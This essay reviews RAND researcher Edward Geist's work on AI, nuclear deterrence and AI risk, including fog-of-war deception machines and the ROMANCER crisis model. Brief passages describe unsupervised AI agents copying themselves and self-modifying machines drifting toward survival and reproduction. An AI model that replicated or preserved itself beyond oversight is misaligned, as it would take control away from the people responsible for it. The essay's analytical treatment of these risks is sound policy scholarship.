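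Geist proposed that AI and robotics researchers develop what he called a security culture. They would keep track of new AI weapons technology and begin "Track II" diplomacy, meaning informal talks between experts who do not represent their governments. Such talks could help prepare for later treaties. The Pugwash conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists discussed nuclear weapons from 1957 onward, are a Cold War precedent. The plan is modest, but demanding for researchers whose employers may be selling the same technology to armed forces.

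### Later papers on AGI and AI risk

Geist returned to the limits of computing ten years after the first article, in which he had asked whether anyone could build a superintelligence. *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), which RAND lists among his work, is about what a superintelligence would still be unable to do. Its subtitle describes it as a preliminary framework for identifying the fundamental limits on artificial general intelligence. The title is only weak evidence that he had changed his mind, since people often grant a premise for the sake of argument. But the new question is more useful to a government, which can plan around a list of things that will stay difficult.

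The same list includes *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance* (2025). Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are very common in work on AI policy, and Geist has also helped colleagues with theirs. RAND's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* thanks him for helpful discussions. The comparison has an obvious weakness, which is that enriching uranium takes an enormous plant, like the ones in Geist's home town, while anyone who obtains the files of a trained AI model can copy them. Geist has pointed out a similarity in how people think about the two, complaining in his 2023 book that both subjects provoke "an astonishing degree of magical thinking from otherwise intelligent people". The line also appears in Vice's *The Future of Nukes Involves AI and Nobody Knows What Happens Next*.

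A paper from March 2026 is harder to reconcile with Geist's views in 2015. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that for humanity to benefit from AI, people must be able to live alongside AI systems and keep meaningful control over their own lives, and rival powers must have a security arrangement stable enough to let them bring that about. They argue that neither is possible without the other. Yuan (2026), who introduced a Chinese version of the paper for a center at Fudan University, was most struck by its claim that Washington and Beijing, though rivals, both want to avoid losing the ability to decide their own course.

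In 2015 Geist told policymakers not to worry about superintelligence, and wanted the money for Bostrom's kind of safety research to go to existing dangers instead. The 2026 paper is a poor guide to his personal opinion, because he is fourth of its five authors. The first author, Joel Predd, set out his own position in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, which he wrote with Jim Mitre. They write that officials now face the possibility that AI will soon match or exceed human performance in nearly every area that matters to economies and armies. That level of performance is close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

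In the NPR interview, Scott Simon asked Geist whether machines might plot to overthrow humanity. Geist said he worried more that they would be "equipped to be more ruthless" than that they would be more intelligent than people. He cited the strategist Thomas Schelling, who observed in the 1960s that the more rational side does not always win a contest of threats. For example, a negotiator who throws away his hearing aid, and makes sure the other side sees it, can no longer hear their objections, so they have a reason to give in. This is a new argument against Bostrom because it implies that a machine with superior intelligence might still not gain power. A ruthless machine of ordinary intelligence would also be worrying, however.

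Geist is the lead author of *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), a paper in *npj Complexity* that derives three indicators of AI risk from models of populations and ecosystems in theoretical ecology. Ecologists use these models to work out when a species will spread, die out or displace its neighbors.

A population model can give a warning about AI. Suppose that 1,000 AI agents are running on the internet without supervision. Each month some copy themselves and others shut down, leaving an average of 1.1 agents for every one running the month before. In two years there will be nearly 10,000. If the average is 0.9 instead, only about 80 will be left. An observer who can estimate this average can tell whether the population will grow, without knowing how intelligent the agents are or what they want.

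This kind of approach fits Geist's views in 2015, when he predicted that self-modifying machines would drift toward survival and reproduction and argued that a machine could be dangerous without being brilliant. The analogy is limited because companies decide which models to copy, retrain or withdraw, so one business decision could change the numbers overnight.

Geist has clearly changed his mind about whether AI risk deserves research, since he now leads some of it. He shows much less sign of having changed his mind about superintelligence itself. He is still looking for fundamental limits on what computers can do, but he no longer seems to see those limits as a reason to fund something other than AI risk research.

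## AI and nuclear deterrence in the 2018 paper and the 2023 book

Geist's first RAND publication on AI was *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), a short paper he wrote with Andrew Lohn, an electrical engineer. Geist and Lohn asked how AI might raise or lower the risk of nuclear war by 2040. The date came from Security 2040, a RAND project on future threats whose first three studies covered AI, 3D printing and the concept of speed, according to RAND's *Perils and Promise Over the Near Horizon*.

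There was no record of AI in a nuclear crisis to study, so Geist and his coauthor collected expert opinion. RAND held three workshops in May and June 2017, with 16, 19 and 15 participants. The first group, in Santa Monica, imagined conflicts in which AI might matter, such as a Pakistani nuclear strike on an invading Indian army or a collapsing North Korea that attacks its neighbors. In San Francisco, AI researchers and nuclear weapons experts argued over what the technology could do. The last group, in Arlington, Virginia, included people from the Pentagon and the State Department, who discussed how to respond.

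The experts disagreed about how far AI would progress, and Geist and Lohn gave little space to the extremes. If AI stalled, not much would change. If it became superintelligent, it would save or destroy humanity, and nuclear weapons would hardly affect the outcome. Most of the paper assumes machines that beat people at many tasks but still make mistakes, which fairly describes AI in 2026.

Geist and Lohn sorted opinions about such machines into three camps. "Complacents" thought that finding hidden missiles or judging a nuclear crisis would remain too hard for AI. "Alarmists" either thought AI would upset the nuclear balance or refused to trust it with any part of a nuclear decision. "Subversionists" stressed how easily an enemy could fool AI. A country that can fool its enemy's tracking system can trust its own missiles to survive, but a country that thinks it can fool its enemy's warning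 system might be tempted to strike first.

The Subversionists had the most influence on Geist's later work. In San Francisco, a group made up mostly of nuclear specialists concluded that AI could track an enemy's missile launchers. Another group, which included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, disagreed. In these networks, one program makes fakes, another tries to detect them, and each improves by competing with the other. The group expected states to use such methods to hide their launchers. Six years later, Geist made a similar idea central to his book.

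### Missile launchers and AI advisers

Russia and China rely heavily on nuclear missiles that move by road or rail. Geist and Lohn used an unpublished RAND model to estimate what it would take to destroy one of these launchers, which can drive away while a weapon is in flight even if its location is known. They found that even with a flight time of only ten minutes, covering one launcher would take three of the large warheads on American Trident submarine missiles or five of the smaller ones. One or two accurate cruise missiles launched from nearby would be enough.

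Better AI can find a mobile launcher sooner and guide a weapon to it, but it can't remove the weapon's flight time, during which the launcher can move. A launcher that drives at 40 kilometers an hour can get about 6.7 kilometers away in ten minutes, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 140 square kilometers. In two minutes it can get only 1.3 kilometers away, and the area shrinks to less than 6 square kilometers.

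An attacker therefore has to put its weapons close to the launchers, which would frighten the other side and might push it to fire first. Geist and Lohn suggested verifiable agreements to keep such weapons at a distance. They also warned that AI might be destabilizing because it works "just well enough to feed uncertainty". A country that fears for its missiles has a reason to build more of them or launch them early, even if the fear is mistaken.

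AI could also advise leaders during a crisis without being connected to the weapons. Geist and Lohn thought it reasonable to expect that by 2040 AI would play parts of military wargames better than people, and that commanders would then come to trust its advice, perhaps too much. There is no data from a real nuclear exchange to train it on, though human advisers lack that experience too. An enemy could also corrupt the training data or discover which patterns of missile launches the system would mistake for something harmless.

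The paper gives less space to the possible benefits. More reliable warning systems could prevent false alarms like the one in 1983, when Soviet equipment falsely indicated an American attack. Better intelligence could make it harder to prepare an attack in secret. Rival states might even share the program that advises them, so that each knew what the other would regard as a provocation. But these benefits depend on fairly equal access to the technology, and a state that fell behind would probably feel less safe. The participants expected the greatest danger just after a new capability appears, when people don't yet know how it fails.

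The participants generally agreed that AI had significant potential to undermine deterrence by 2040, though Geist and Lohn said nobody could predict which scenario would happen. That agreement is weak evidence of how likely the danger is. The paper says the AI engineers who attended were probably more interested in AI safety than most of their colleagues, so the workshops may have underrepresented the Complacents. The account of how AI might undermine deterrence is more useful. Lohn and Geist (2018) stressed in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* commentary, *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?*, that AI could make nuclear war more likely without ever controlling a weapon.

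### From the workshops to the book

Over the next five years Geist contributed to several RAND projects on military AI. Besides the studies of the Pentagon's readiness and of machine learning in command, his RAND publications include two volumes on technology for Air Force intelligence analysis (2021) and a study of how new technologies affect deterrence (2022). The intelligence work is close to the book's central problem, how to turn large amounts of sensor data into a reliable picture.

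The book's main idea appeared in print four years before the book did. In *Military Deception* (2019), Geist and Blumenthal noted that most people expected information technology to help "finders" more than "hiders", and argued that AI might do the reverse. They used the term "fog of war machines" for automated planners that would deceive and confuse an enemy. Geist already had a fellowship from the Smith Richardson Foundation to write about AI and nuclear warfare.

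In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), Geist challenges the military's old hope of being able to find and target enemy forces anywhere. He traces this hope back to SAGE, the computerized American air defense network of the 1950s. After the 1991 Gulf War, some commanders thought they had nearly achieved it, and in 1996 the Air force chief of staff predicted that it would become possible in the first quarter of the 21st century to find and target anything moving on the earth's surface. When the targets are nuclear weapons, this ability is also feared. Geist cites the arms control expert Rose Gottemoeller, who warned in 2021 that sensors everywhere, combined with big data analysis, were making even submarines and mobile missiles vulnerable.

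### Why more data may not lift the fog

*More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a review by Herbert Lin, a senior research scholar at Stanford, gives the fullest published account of Geist's technical argument. Lin calls the book essential reading and divides its case against total awareness into a problem with the data and a problem with the computation.

Some of the data is wrong. An enemy may have planted a report, a sensor may be faulty, and, as Geist puts it, "meteorologists might be drunk or simply incompetent". An analyst therefore needs a theory about which reports to ignore. Collecting more data doesn't provide that theory, because nobody knows how far to trust the new data either.

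The computational problem is intractability, which Geist had also cited in his 2015 argument against superintelligence. Many situations on the ground could produce the same sensor readings. Further readings rule some of them out but also give the computer more data to reconcile. Geist compares this to a nightmarish bureaucracy in which a clerk who receives one form may demand another before signing, so that even diligent clerks could take centuries to approve a request.

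In a simplified case, a satellite photographs ten identical trucks, then photographs ten trucks again an hour later. There are about 3.6 million ways to match the trucks in the two pictures. A third picture raises the number of possible histories to about 13 trillion. Computers can find the best match between two pictures without trying every combination, but for three or more pictures the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly.

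Lin accepts the argument but adds two qualifications. Intractability describes the worst case, which commanders may seldom or never face, and an approximate answer may be good enough. For some problems, a program can guarantee a result within a factor of two of the best possible one with far less computation. The guarantee depends on assumptions about the problem, and if those are wrong, the answer may be far off. But a designer who understands the problem well could still give a commander a very useful system.

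These qualifications seriously weaken any claim that AI can't greatly improve a commander's view of a conventional battle. They matter less for a disarming nuclear strike, because the defender can deliberately make the attacker's problem harder and an approximate answer may leave some missiles intact.

If a country has 100 mobile launchers and an attacker has an independent 95 percent chance of finding and destroying each one, the chance that none survives is 0.95 to the 100th power, or about 0.6 percent. On average, five would survive. The attacker would need a success rate of about 99.3 percent against each launcher to have a 50 percent chance of destroying them all. It would also have to deal with any submarines.

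This calculation is weak because it assumes that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. If all the launchers give off the same radio signal and the attacker has learned to recognize it, they may all survive or all be destroyed. In the extreme case, an attacker with a 95 percent chance of destroying each launcher also has a 95 percent chance of destroying all 100. A defender therefore needs different kinds of launchers as well as many of them. But an attacker can't test its method on the real force without starting the war, so it would have to rely on an estimate and risk losing its cities if the estimate was wrong.

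Lin thinks most writing on AI and stability leaves out the defender's response, and he finds it absurd to think that a nuclear power would watch its forces become vulnerable and do nothing. The defender knows its own equipment better than the attacker does and can test countermeasures against simulated attacks. When missile defenses appeared, for example, the superpowers built missiles with several warheads and devices to help the warheads get through.

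This is persuasive about survival but less so about safety, because a country can keep its deterrent and still make accidental war more likely. Geist and Lohn had described how Russia, worried about its mobile launchers, was developing a nuclear-armed underwater drone and reinvesting in large missiles in fixed silos. The silo missiles might have to be launched before an attack reached them, which leaves leaders little time to discover a false alarm.

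### Fog-of-war machines

In the book, Geist argues that AI's most important effect may be to help countries hide. A fog-of-war machine is an AI system that deceives and confuses an opponent, whereas most military AI is meant to give its owner a clearer picture. Such a machine might control decoys, forge radio and radar signals, or design objects that fool an enemy's image recognition software. Geist and Blumenthal suggested going beyond convincing fakes and creating scenes that make no sense to people or machines.

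A small calculation shows why this could work. Suppose an attacker's software examines 10 real launchers and 90 decoys. It flags 95 percent of the launchers but only 5 percent of the decoys, so about two-thirds of the flagged objects are real. The defender then improves the decoys until the software flags 90 percent of them, even though the attacker's sensors are no worse than before. Only about one flagged object in ten is then real, and the attacker has to strike about 90 targets to hit nine or ten launchers.

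Çise Karadeniz of Istanbul University, who reviewed the book for *Insight Turkey* in 2025, calls these machines one of its most inventive contributions. Geist takes his illustration from the film *WarGames*, in which a military computer called WOPR nearly starts a nuclear war. According to Karadeniz, Geist thinks a country's real task is to build an "Anti-WOPR" that keeps the enemy from forming a reliable picture of the situation. He also proposes "engineered multistability", which means creating situations that an opponent could reasonably interpret in several ways without being able to tell which is correct.

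It is much less clear whether what Geist calls a "deception-dominant world" would be safer. Hidden missiles are hard to destroy, which discourages a first strike. But the same methods could hide preparations for an attack or weapons that a treaty forbids, and an opponent who can't tell what is happening may assume the worst. Geist and Blumenthal expected "a more jittery world", because neither side could be sure that the other's openness wasn't an elaborate fake.

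Karadeniz praises the book's concepts but finds that it says too little about non-Western views and regions such as South Asia and the Middle East, and offers no specific policies for arms control or crises. The missing policies are the more serious gap, since deception makes agreements harder to verify. South Asia matters too, because India and Pakistan are neighbors, and short flight times made mobile launchers vulnerable in the RAND model.

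### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Analysts have continued to worry about AI that finds missiles since the book was published. SIPRI (2025), a paper from the Stockholm peace research institute, examines how AI that supports decisions and autonomy in systems that could threaten an enemy's nuclear forces might create a risk of nuclear escalation. Geist and Lohn chose two similar cases in 2018.

Horowitz (2026) cites the 2018 paper in a *Texas National Security Review* article, where he sets out arguments on both sides of whether AI threatens stability. His own framework concerns how technological progress and beliefs about it affect the risks governments will take in putting AI into nuclear systems. Geist and Lohn had made the related point that rivals' perceptions of AI could matter as much as what it can do.

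Geist told Scott Simon on NPR that he worried about ruthless machines, according to KBIA's transcript. When Simon asked whether they would be ruthless because they lack morality, Geist answered that people too often lack scruples themselves. Simon was most alarmed by the book's statement that some nuclear wars are "potentially winnable". Geist explained that this is true only if the opponent lets you win, for example if a president mistakes a real attack for a false alarm and does not retaliate in time. Deception can therefore threaten deterrence even when every missile survives.

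He nevertheless calls the book's conclusion a case for "tempered optimism". He told Simon that a third party would still find it very hard to trick the United States and Russia into attacking each other, partly because of how governments confirm that an attack is under way. He advised hedging against known threats without fatalism and making policies that would withstand threats nobody yet takes seriously. This advice is sensible, but it recommends an attitude more than it shows that the risk is low.

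### ROMANCER and the future of warfare

In December 2025 RAND published a prototype tool for studying some of these dangers. *The RAND Ontological Model for Assessing Nuclear Crisis Escalation Risk (ROMANCER)* (Geist, Goldfeld and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool, a set of Python modules that simulate nuclear crises. Users supply assumptions about how the decision-makers think, the courses of action they might take, and the setting of the crisis. The program represents the decision-makers as agents and simulates how they react to one another. Users can then judge which courses of action carry more risk of escalation than they expected, perhaps because one side misperceives the other or acts irrationally.

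The team was inspired by a RAND model of the 1970s but put much less emphasis on military operations and more on thinking and emotion. They don't claim that ROMANCER can predict what a particular leader will do or identify a good strategy. This restraint is wise because nobody can check the model against a real nuclear war. ROMANCER's advantage over a wargame is that analysts can repeat a crisis many times and change one assumption at a time. They might find that a plan looks safe only when both sides read each other's signals correctly, which is worth knowing even if the probabilities are guesses.

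Geist's newest work on military AI is mostly about conventional war. He and six coauthors, led by Zachary Burdette, wrote the RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026). It covers the competitions between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, centralized and decentralized command, and cyber offense and cyber defense. The team recommends that the US military use AI in ways that exploit "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience".

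The argument for using large numbers of robots relies on the Lanchester square law, a formula from the First World War that measures a force's strength as its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* gives the example of 300 robot fighters, each nine times as lethal as an enemy drone, against 950 drones. The fighters' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 survivors. The example shows how cheap robots could make numbers matter more. However, the formula assumes that every aircraft can fight at once, which real air forces seldom manage.

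The authors expect leaders to keep setting goals and local units to keep choosing how to reach them ("mission command"), because each level knows things the other doesn't. They think AI could favor defenders in cyber operations by helping programmers write code with fewer flaws, although the AI would itself become a target.

The report's discussion of hiding and finding is the part closest to Geist's book. It describes fog-of-war machines that would direct swarms of decoys, move troops when no satellite is overhead, and sometimes reveal real forces to add to the confusion. These tactics might help the United States in a conventional war, but they could also make it harder for a nuclear-armed opponent to tell whether its nuclear forces were under attack.
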